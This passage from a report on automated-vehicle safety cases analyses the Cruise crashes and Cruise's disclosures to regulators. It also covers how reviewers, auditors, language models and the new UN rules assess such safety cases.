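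The robotaxi's attempt at recovery left it in the path that the Prius actually took. Cruise argued that its car "had to decide between two different risk scenarios" (Euronews, 2022) and chose the one less likely to end in a serious collision. But Cruise also determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, so the choice was not limited to two bad options.

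Cruise disabled unprotected left turns across its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. In effect, it withdrew the claim about the turn until it had new evidence. It released new software on 6 July and then gradually reintroduced the turns. The recall of 80 vehicles became public in September, after all of them had received the new software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that NHTSA had suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public.

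Cruise said that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. If the Prius had turned right, Cruise could have reported the same number of turns with no incident and claimed, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate below about one in 41,000, even though the software would still have contained the faulty prediction. With one collision, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million, and even the lowest of these rates exceeds the illustrative budget of one collision per 20 million turns.

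Cruise called the crash a "singular, exceptional event" and said the new software would prevent a recurrence. Passing a simulation of one crash is weak support for reintroducing a manoeuvre, because the next driver may come from another lane or change direction later. The developer also needs to test many variations, including some in which the oncoming car does turn.

Those tests have to count unnecessary braking as well as collisions. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars, which led to another recall. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* identifies the risk as a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. Uber had delayed braking in Tempe to avoid unnecessary stops, whereas Cruise's car braked hard because of a wrong prediction. A safety case therefore needs limits on both late braking and unnecessary braking.

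### San Francisco, 2023: the pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two reports that it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. The main events, counted from the moment the robotaxi hit her, were:

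| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps onto the crossing against the signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, then stops in the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The ADS orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
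| 1.78 | 0 | It stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Rising to 7.7 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the pedestrian if its automated driving system (ADS) had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so the ADS would have had to react instantly to her landing. Exponent also concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Its own calculation suggests otherwise, because braking at any time within the next two seconds would have been early enough.

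The ADS was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the ADS checked only whether either would enter its own path, not whether they might hit each other. The robotaxi also accelerated by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, which left it less time to stop. Koopman criticises this too, because California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

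The pull-over is harder to defend than the first impact. A safety case would have claimed that the robotaxi reaches a minimal risk condition after a collision. Cruise's software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to pull over after a side impact, which it treated as less severe. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision detector relied on picked up only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly recorded a side impact.

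The robotaxi did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it moved after being stationary for a twentieth of a second. A remote assistant connected within five seconds, but by then the robotaxi was already dragging the woman underneath it. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The robotaxi stopped because it registered abnormal wheel movement, without recognising that a person was underneath. If it had not registered that movement, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

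The failed assumption was that a stopped car reduces risk by moving out of traffic. This is reasonable after many faults, but after hitting a person the car first has to locate them. Koopman recommends that the car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that Cruise may have chosen the immediate pull-over because the public and city officials had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. The published report does not confirm this.

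Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Analysts who looked only for malfunctions, the subject of ISO 26262, could therefore have found nothing wrong. The weaknesses were in the design and the map, which ISO 21448 covers.

Cruise's crash rate would not have revealed them either. Quinn Emanuel's report describes this crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. At the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark, there would have been between one and two such injuries over that distance.

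### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video fully and clearly, and Cruise did not point out the dragging. The company showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began.

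Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Koopman notes that two senior employees had approved a draft without it. Cruise included it in a third report on 2 November, nine days after California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

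Whatever the motive, the omission removed the most important evidence against the claim about the minimal risk condition. A regulator who knew only about the first impact could reasonably have blamed the Nissan's driver and would have had no reason to question the pull-over. Meanwhile, Cruise kept its fleet running. Its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. Unless Cruise had already changed the software, its other cars could have made the same manoeuvre for another three weeks.

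The omission also weakened the claim that Cruise finds and corrects its safety problems. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood behind the car, and a remote assistant had seen and heard the bumps. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and its managers learned about the dragging only after an engineer examined the remote assistance data. A safety case that depends on monitoring after launch needs evidence that such observations reach the people who can stop the fleet.

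In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had offered to pay $75,000 over the alleged cover-up, for which it could have been fined $1.5 million.

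### How much to infer from an investigation

Investigations are good at finding failures that have several causes in combination. The dragging happened only because a person was under the car, the software misread the impact and the map contained an error. A developer could test the collision detector, the map and the pull-over separately and get good results from each without ever testing them together. Crash rates would include the event only after it had happened, and would count it as a single injury.

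Developers can also use an investigation to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. In Tempe the software discarded the woman's earlier positions, and in San Francisco it lost track of where the pedestrian was. A reviewer of another company's safety case could ask what the car does whenever it loses track of a person who was nearby a second earlier, which is more useful than asking whether it can handle a woman with a bicycle on that road in Tempe.

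Hindsight makes lessons like these look more obvious than they were. Cruise employees called the sequence of events in October 2023 an "insane hypothetical", while Koopman considers it foreseeable that a car will throw a pedestrian into another lane. But anyone could have asked what happens if a person is under the robotaxi when it pulls over, without predicting the Nissan's part in the crash. The jaywalker in Tempe was even easier to foresee, given how Uber trained its operators.

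A few cases cannot show how common a weakness is. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that NHTSA had opened 45 special investigations since 2016 into crashes that may have involved automated driving or driver assistance, and that the June 2022 crash was the first to involve Cruise. Investigators mostly see events that caused harm or attracted attention. If the Prius had braked in time, the same wrong prediction would probably have left no public record. The absence of investigated crashes is therefore poor evidence that a safety claim is true, although a crash can prove one false.

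The companies also control much of the evidence. The public account of the June 2022 crash comes largely from Cruise. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, published its report with many passages blacked out, and did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Volvo, Uber and Cruise each assessed their own systems, so their claims that other software would have prevented a crash also need checking.

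The NTSB record is the strongest of the three. Its investigators also depended on Uber for data, but they checked the car's recorded movements against separate records from Volvo's equipment and found them consistent. They visited the site at night and established that an attentive operator would have had a clear view of the pedestrian. Cruise's recall report for the left turn includes no comparable check, so it is good evidence that the prediction failed but much weaker evidence that the new software fixed the problem.

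## How developers and outside assessors review a safety case

A reviewer tries to find faulty steps in a safety argument before launch. In the Uber and Cruise arguments, investigators found them only after people had been hurt. The reviewer first checks whether the smaller claims are enough to support the claim above them. In the miniature case for the turn across traffic they weren't, because none of them covered pedestrians.

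The reviewer then checks that each piece of evidence is sound and relevant to its claim. For example, anyone who compared the SMIRK team's test with its written requirement could have seen that the test allowed more repeated misses than the requirement did.

Reviewers can't check some claims from the documents alone. Uber's own operators, for example, knew that its assumption about crosswalks was false. Reviewers also have to check that the company does what its documents say. A reviewer who confirmed only that Uber's cars had a camera facing the operator would have missed that managers rarely checked the recordings.

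Tim Kelly, who turned GSN into a method, published a procedure for reviewing arguments in 2007. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks that its structure is well formed, checks that it contains enough detail to understand, and only then tries to defeat it. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) adds a first step, in which the assessor decides how rigorous the review should be, given how much safety depends on the system. Under this guidance, the assessor also assesses the developer's judgements about acceptable risk separately from the argument and evidence.

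### Waymo's case credibility assessment

Waymo judges its own safety case with a method that Favarò and colleagues call a case credibility assessment. The method has two parts, plus a check on implementation. Waymo devised it before writing a formal safety case, so it guided the people writing the case as well as those reviewing it.

In the top-down half of the review, reviewers examine the argument by asking whether each acceptance criterion is reasonable, including the choice of measure and target, and then whether all the criteria together support the top claim without fallacies. In the bottom-up half, they examine the evidence by assessing how rigorously engineers produced each result, how consistently the engineers followed the process, and whether the analysis covered everything it needed to.

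Waymo's collision avoidance tests show why a safety case needs both bottom-up and top-down review. A bottom-up reviewer would examine the simulator and the choice of scenarios, and might find nothing wrong. A top-down reviewer should notice that the tests leave out conflicts the robotaxi starts, such as when it turns across traffic, and look for other evidence on those turns.

The implementation check tests whether the company does what its safety case describes. Waymo uses internal audits, self-assessments and lessons from its fleet for this check. These are part of its safety management system, the company's processes for finding and correcting safety problems. The people who run these checks work for the company that wants to launch, which limits how much an outsider can infer from a good result.

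### Scoring one claim

*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to score part of this assessment. Reviewers give each claim one rating for procedural support, meaning the company has specified a process, and another for implementation support, meaning it can show that it follows the process. They rate the status of each piece of evidence separately.

For example, a safety case might claim that engineers test before every release whether the robotaxi gives way to people on the exit crossing. The claim, the documents and the scale from 0 (no support) to 3 (full support) are invented.

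| Item | What the reviewer finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | An approved procedure requires track tests by day and at night | 3 |
| Implementation support | Engineers made 40 daytime runs for this release and none at night | 1 |
| Status of the procedure | Current and signed | 3 |
| Status of the test records | Complete for the daytime runs, but no second engineer has checked them | 2 |
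| Status of the list of crossings | Two years old, from before the ODD grew | 1 |

The separate scores are more useful than the average of 2, which sounds adequate even though nobody has tested the release at night. From the separate scores, the developer can see that it needs to make the night runs and update the list. Reviewers can also see that the engineers followed only half of a procedure, even if it is well written.

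Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the robotaxi gives way to pedestrians. Suppose the engineers make the night runs and the car hits the dummy in two of 40. The claim that they tested the release as the procedure requires would be true, but the results would contradict the claim that the car does not hit pedestrians. Someone therefore has to check what the results show, as well as confirm that they exist.

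The scores also would not show that a test was missing if the procedure never required it, such as one in which the robotaxi stops for a pedestrian with its rear still in the oncoming lane. The top-down review is meant to find such gaps. Schnelle and colleagues present their scoring as a starting point that is not conclusive on its own, and they intend the results mainly to help the developer decide internally what to improve.

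### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. For the safety case, the auditors reviewed Waymo's policies on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the whole process. They also interviewed employees to check that practice followed policy.

TÜV SÜD reviewed the safety case against ISO 15026-2, which sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, and a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The consortium's guide (AVSC, 2025), published on 14 October, gives principles, criteria and examples for judging whether evidence supports a claim. Beuse (2025) reports in *Guiding the Industry* that Aurora helped write the guide and that it focuses on the lowest-level claims,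 which are detailed enough for tests to settle directly.

According to Waymo, the programme followed all the AVSC guidance and satisfied the ISO requirements. This is reasonable evidence that Waymo has a defined process and that the employees interviewed use it. An auditor who interviews staff might discover something like Uber's unwatched recordings, which a review of documents alone would miss.

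Auditing a developer's safety programme is a different task from assessing whether its vehicle is safe. Suppose Waymo's policy requires a committee to approve every target, and the committee follows the policy but approves a target that lets the vehicle fail to give way too often. An auditor of the programme could find the process in order, but an assessor of the vehicle would have to decide whether the target was strict enough and whether the test results met it.

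Waymo's announcement describes the audit's scope, the standards and the favourable outcome, but does not include the audit report, the number of claims TÜV SÜD sampled, or any corrections the auditors asked for. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) sets a stricter standard by asking whether the company's vehicle offering has itself passed a safety case audit by competent independent auditors. Waymo's description of the audit is not enough to show that it meets this standard.

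### PlusAI's readiness score

PlusAI publishes a "Safety Case Readiness" score, given as a single percentage, every six months. PlusAI (2026) put it at 93.4 per cent for the first half of 2026. The score had been 75 per cent in the second half of 2024, 86 per cent six months later and 90.1 per cent at the end of 2025. The company intends to reach 100 per cent before it launches driverless trucks in 2027.

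The score measures progress towards completing the engineering evidence PlusAI considers necessary. PlusAI (2025) described it as a measure of how mature and complete the safety case framework is. Neither announcement gives a formula, so outsiders can't tell whether a minor document counts as much as a braking test.

The 93.4 per cent figure measures how much of the safety case is finished, not the probability that the truck is safe. If a safety case had 500 equally weighted claims, finishing 467 would give this score. The other 33 might concern training records, or they might include the claim that the truck brakes for a person lying in the lane. If the braking claim were unfinished, the top claim would lack adequate support, however high the score.

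Even if every claim had evidence, the score would not be a probability, because a claim with evidence can still be false. Suppose all 500 claims have evidence, each is 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and their errors are independent. The chance that every claim is true is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. This figure is not an estimate of safety, because real claims aren't independent and some false ones would be harmless.

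The list of required evidence can also change. During the first half of 2026, PlusAI released software that added night driving and construction zones. New conditions normally require new claims, which would lower the score until there was evidence to support them. The score rose anyway, perhaps because the framework had included those conditions from the start. A reader would need the number of claims at each date to check this.

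The score is still useful as a warning. PlusAI has publicly committed to finishing the evidence before launch, so it would have to explain a launch at 96 per cent.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, shares Charles Haddon-Cave's concern that people who write safety cases may only gather support for a conclusion they have already assumed. Writers who do this interpret doubtful results generously and stop looking once the case seems complete. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they already do in hazard analysis.

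The Nimrod aircraft, whose loss killed 14 people, is the standard example of a failed safety case. Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which wrote it, had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

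The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft contained plain signs that it was unfinished, but its reviewers did not stop it. Britain's armed forces kept using safety cases after the Nimrod inquiry, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* gives guidance on them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which considers using them for advanced AI models, repeats the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review.

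Favarò and colleagues acknowledge Leveson's objection and hope that publishing Waymo's methods will counter the belief that only favourable information gets into a safety case. Publication helps people criticise the methods, but the evidence is private, so they can't tell whether Waymo left out an unfavourable result.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, lists confirmation bias together with two related weaknesses, writing the case after the design is finished and treating it as paperwork. Hawkins expects more from changing the process than from new notations or tools, and proposes that people writing a safety case look for ways the system may not be safe. If a reviewer finds, while the robotaxi is still being designed, that a queue blocks a sensor's view, engineers can move the sensor. If the reviewer finds this a month before launch, they will be tempted to change the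 safety argument instead of the design.

### Fallacies and confidence scores

Even honest authors can make mistakes in reasoning. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies for people who write and review safety arguments, based on surveys of general fallacies and real safety arguments. Two of the fallacies fit the Uber and Cruise crashes well. Arguing from ignorance means treating the absence of known failures as proof of safety, as Uber might have done with the 50,000 trips along its test route. Fallacious composition means assuming that a whole is safe because its parts are, as Cruise might have done if each part of its pull-over had passed its own tests.

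Checking for fallacies can miss false premises, such as Uber's assumption about crosswalks, because an argument can be logical and still rest on one. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), most earlier work on evaluating the logic of such arguments focused on fallacies, and tools that check an argument's structure do little to examine its evidence.

Some researchers calculate how much confidence the top claim deserves. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), for example, assigns a degree of belief to the parts of the argument and uses a Bayesian network to calculate the resulting belief in the top claim. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such techniques in 2017 and found that proponents usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a historical study.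 They also found that the techniques could produce implausible results. They concluded that the techniques need further validation before anyone relies on the numbers to approve a critical system.

Averaging and multiplying, two simple rules for combining confidence, illustrate the problem. Suppose a case has ten branches, nine with 99 per cent confidence and one, on pedestrians, with no evidence. Averaging gives 89 per cent, which nearly hides the missing evidence. Multiplying gives zero, which is more sensible, but it also gives lower results for more detailed arguments. Ten claims at 99 per cent each give 90 per cent. If the author divides the same argument more carefully into 100 claims at 99 per cent each, the result falls to 37 per cent.

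These numbers could also help a developer decide which test to run next. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) look for the parts of the argument where more confidence would most improve confidence in the top claim. This use is less risky than relying on the numbers for a launch decision, where an error in the calculation could hurt people. An error here could still send engineers to the wrong branch and waste some effort, so a reviewer should check that small changes in the assumed values don't alter the ranking of those parts.

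### Searching for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed the fullest reply to the charge of confirmation bias. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, the people writing a safety case must actively search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its argument, and record each one and how they resolved it. They should be able to say that no doubt they know of would overturn the conclusion. Some doubts will remain, and they must state these and justify accepting them.

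For the turn across traffic, the developer might claim that the ADS detects oncoming vehicles at 110 metres. A reviewer objects that every test vehicle was a car, and that motorcycles are narrower and have a single headlight. The developer adds 300 independent night runs with motorcycles and records no misses, which supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent. The reviewer can then ask about a motorcycle riding just in front of a van, where the van's headlights might mask the motorcycle's. If the developer decides not to test this situation, it should explain why in the safety case and estimate how often the situation occurs.

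Bloomfield and Rushby also reject the idea that a single number can express confidence. They want reviewers to examine the positive support for the claims, the defeaters and how they were resolved, and any remaining doubts. Readers of such a case can see what worried its authors, which they couldn't learn from a score such as 93.4 per cent.

How well the method works depends on how thoroughly the author searches for defeaters. An author who wants to launch can record 50 easy defeaters and overlook the one that matters, so a long list doesn't prove that the search was thorough. Asking people outside the engineering team, such as vehicle operators, makes such an oversight less likely.

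### What makes an assessor independent

An outsider is more likely to raise an awkward defeater, provided they have nothing to lose by doing so. ISO 26262 grades a reviewer's independence by position in the company. At the highest level, the reviewer works in a different department from the person who produced the work. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman considers this insufficient because a reviewer in another department may still answer to an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date, or hold stock options that become worthless if the launch is late.

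Koopman defines a review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular result. UL 4600 requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest and the basis of their competence. They must not have worked on the system's development, and their managers must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body has to accredit their independence.

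An assessor who meets these conditions can still be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. So when a company says its safety case has passed independent assessment, it is worth asking who paid the assessor and who could dismiss them.

Koopman argues that a consulting firm can help a developer prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but loses its independence if it does both. Few people know the field well enough to review a safety case, and many of them also write cases. One safety consultant credited in the reviewers' guidance from Zenzic (2021) had both written and reviewed cases for British vehicle trials. Doing both kinds of work is acceptable if the consultant never reviews a case they helped to write.

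*Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a three-stage outside assessment that Wagner has applied to several developers' cases. Assessors trace the argument to cases that others have reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and then evaluate the quality of the evidence. Developers receive findings throughout development, early enough to act on them.

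This is efficient, and comparing a case with a template should quickly expose a missing branch. It won't expose a branch that the template also lacks, and Wagner helped to write the Open Autonomy template. An assessor who reviews a case repeatedly may also be reluctant to criticise a fix they suggested earlier, so the developer could bring in someone new for the final review.

The assessment also needs consequences. Koopman asks whether a negative opinion blocks the release, goes on a list of required actions, or is advice that executives can ignore. If the company can't launch without a positive assessment, managers who want to meet the deadline have a reason to fix the problems. QinetiQ had that kind of power over the Nimrod case, but its signature was not an effective safeguard because nobody there had read the reports.

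### Do reviewers find the flaws?

Few experiments have tested how well people review safety cases. In a related task, people used a catalogue of guidelines to look for security flaws in software designs. Of the flaws they reported, 92.6 per cent were real, but they missed about half of the flaws in the designs. If safety reviewers did equally well, a developer could trust most of their complaints but could not assume that the rest of the case was sound.

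A second reviewer can catch flaws the first missed, and the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer found half of the flaws that the first did. If the two worked independently and every flaw was equally easy to find, the second probably found about half of all the flaws, so there are about 20 in total. Together they found 16, which leaves about four. The number remaining is likely to be higher, because people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

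Planting known flaws gives a more direct measurement. *Tampered ML* (2026) inserts one realistic flaw into the design of an experiment from a published machine-learning paper and tests whether AI models detect it. Human reviewers check the flaws first. Each sees the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and chooses the sounder one or answers "unclear". The reviewer then learns what the flaw was and judges whether it was fair and consequential.

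The same method would work for safety cases. An organiser could delete the night tests from a list of evidence, or change the assumed speed of oncoming traffic from 70 km/h to 50, and give the altered case to assessors. If they found 10 of 20 planted flaws, their true detection rate for such flaws would probably be between 27 and 73 per cent. To resemble a real review, the test would have to give assessors hundreds of claims and no unaltered copy for comparison.

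### Language models as authors and reviewers

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, so researchers have tried to automate both writing and reviewing them. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) is a thesis on automating the writing. In related experiments, Sivakumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to produce safety cases for an X-ray system and for a vehicle component that recognises tyre noise, then compared them with existing ones. They judged the model's arguments moderately accurate and reasonable, and close in meaning to the originals.

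Reviewers learn little from how closely a new safety case resembles a good one. A language model trained on many examples can write that the robotaxi detects pedestrians in rain and cite a test report, whether or not the report supports the claim. Automatic drafting also makes the paperwork exercise that Haddon-Cave described much easier to carry out. Engineers who struggle to write a claim sometimes discover that they can't support it, and they may miss the problem if a model writes the claim for them.

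*LLMs as Judges* (2025) turns established review criteria into formal rules and puts them in the prompt of a model that does the review. Of the four models it compares (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), most reviewed relatively well and DeepSeek-R1 did best, but people still had to refine the reviews. All four are now well behind the best models, so the ranking is out of date and a current model would probably do better. Many of the criteria concern the form of the argument, so an argument can meet them and still rest on a false assumption.

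Other researchers use language models to suggest defeaters. A 2024 system called CoDefeater found both known defeaters and plausible new ones in trials on two systems. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* calls such approaches promising, but limited in coverage and dependent on human judgement. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) tries to automate the task of separating useful suggestions from the rest. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and track defeaters.

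Using a model to suggest defeaters is safer than using it to approve a case. If a model suggests 100 defeaters and only ten are real, an engineer who spends ten minutes on each will spend 15 hours on the false ones but find ten problems to fix. If a model wrongly approves the argument about the exit crossing, nobody may look at it again before launch. A developer that uses a model to write the case should not also use it to review the case, for the same reason that UL 4600 excludes people who worked on the design from reviewing it.

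A model that reads only the documents has the same limits as a person who does. It can't interview the operators to find out whether they follow the written procedures.

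## What regulators require and check

A developer can usually ignore advice against a launch from an assessor it hired, but some regulators can keep the vehicle off the road. Regulators differ in whether they read the safety case, whether they judge it themselves, and whether they can refuse the vehicle before it carries passengers.

### Type approval and self-certification

Under type approval, a manufacturer submits a type of vehicle to a public authority before selling it. The authority checks the type and declares that it conforms to the regulation. According to a treaty text published by the European Commission (2015), the manufacturer then certifies that each vehicle it builds is identical to the approved type. The EU, Japan and South Korea use this system.

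The United States uses self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards, and no authority approves them first. NHTSA intervenes later through investigations and recalls.

Suppose a developer has never tested how its robotaxi turns left across the path of oncoming motorcycles. A type approval authority could notice this and withhold approval until the developer runs the tests. Under self-certification, the developer decides whether the omission matters, and NHTSA might learn of it only after a crash.

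Because of this difference, the UN's vehicle regulation forum, WP.29, adopted two versions of its rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and those that apply it recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the GTR as a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into its own law.

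A UN official told Xinhua that the United States had endorsed the global rules for driverless vehicles (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). The endorsement doesn't oblige American developers to do anything yet. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members are expected to start incorporating a global technical regulation into national law, but a country that finds it cannot only has to give its reasons in writing to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations.

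Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. Individual countries can choose not to apply it from that date.

Mutual recognition makes it important which authority grants an approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competencies of approval authorities also covers authorities that receive an approval from another country. Britain's representative answered that it covers only the authority granting the approval. A developer could therefore apply to the least demanding authority, and the others would have to rely on its judgement.

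### What the UN safety case must show

The UN rules cover Level 3 and above. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the trade association for the American car industry, commented on the draft GTR clause by clause in February 2026. The details below come from that draft. The last amendments before the June vote mostly changed numbering and punctuation, but they also changed the requirements on fallback and data recording.

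In the draft, the safety case consists of a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument of claims, reasoning and evidence. It must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that no single method is sufficient.

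Some more specific requirements are that the ADS must follow the traffic rules wherever it operates and that its driving "shall not cause collisions". The second applies to the turn across traffic. If the robotaxi pulls out in front of a car that has right of way and the two collide, the robotaxi has caused the collision, however good the fleet's average is.

The Alliance objects that nobody can meet an absolute ban, because sensors get blocked and other drivers behave unpredictably. It prefers a requirement to avoid unreasonable risk. The objection is partly right, since no finite number of turns can prove that a car will never cause a crash. An authority applying the clause must decide how much evidence is enough, and the draft gives no figure.

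Another clause requires the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 would not have done so if it had followed this rule. The Alliance points out that help can take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A car waiting in a traffic lane is also a hazard, but moving it before anyone has checked underneath can be much more dangerous.

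The Alliance and Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, both criticise the comparison with a competent and careful driver. The Alliance says that nobody can measure it yet, and Consumer Reports also wants objective criteria. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could use a reference driver, as Waymo does with NIEON, or an approach based on behaviour. Two developers could then both claim to meet the standard after comparing their cars with drivers of different ability. The Alliance's preferred test, unreasonable risk, wouldn't solve this problem because it has no agreed measure either.

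### What the authority audits and tests

The draft gives the authority three things to examine.

The safety management system is one of the things regulators check. It covers development, production, deployment and monitoring, and extends to suppliers. The draft does not specify how often audits take place or clearly define the qualifications an auditor needs.

The authority also assesses the test environments, including whether simulations are credible. The draft requires details down to the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance would rather have authorities examine the simulator's results, which is reasonable because comparing simulated turns with the same turns on a track shows more about a simulator than its engineers' qualifications do.

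Finally, the authority assesses the safety case itself. The manufacturer must also arrange an independent review, but the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must be from outside the company. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate, as ISO 26262 does. Koopman considers this too weak. If authorities accept internal review, they may be the first people outside the company to read the safety case.

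Each country can run its own confirmatory tests, including on real roads. The draft does not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance sees a risk of duplicated work, but vague scenarios also keep developers from predicting the tests and tuning their software to them.

Confirmatory tests can't establish a low collision rate. If an authority ran 20 turns across traffic without a collision, the true rate for those conditions could still be as high as 14 per cent. The authority would learn more by choosing turns that the developer had already simulated and measuring how long the real car takes to clear the oncoming lane. Twenty measurements would show whether the simulator underestimated that time by half a second.

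The Alliance argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. It adds that the draft sets no deadline for a decision and provides no appeal. Deadlines and appeals are easy to add, but the lack of capacity is more serious, and it is also a reason to trust approvals less. An overstretched authority could sign off a safety case without reading it, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod's.

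The rules need more work. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end driving models. It is concerned that investigators may not be able to reproduce such a model's decision or find the cause of a crash.

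A guidance document is meant to help authorities apply the rules consistently. It explains and illustrates the requirements without adding obligations. It covers the structure of the safety case, the credibility of simulations and the events that manufacturers must report. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027. The first applicants under Regulation No. 185 could therefore submit their safety cases about two months before the guidance is final.

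### What manufacturers must report in service

The draft requires manufacturers to make three kinds of report after launch. They must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and periodically report wider trends. The vehicle must also carry a data storage system for automated driving.

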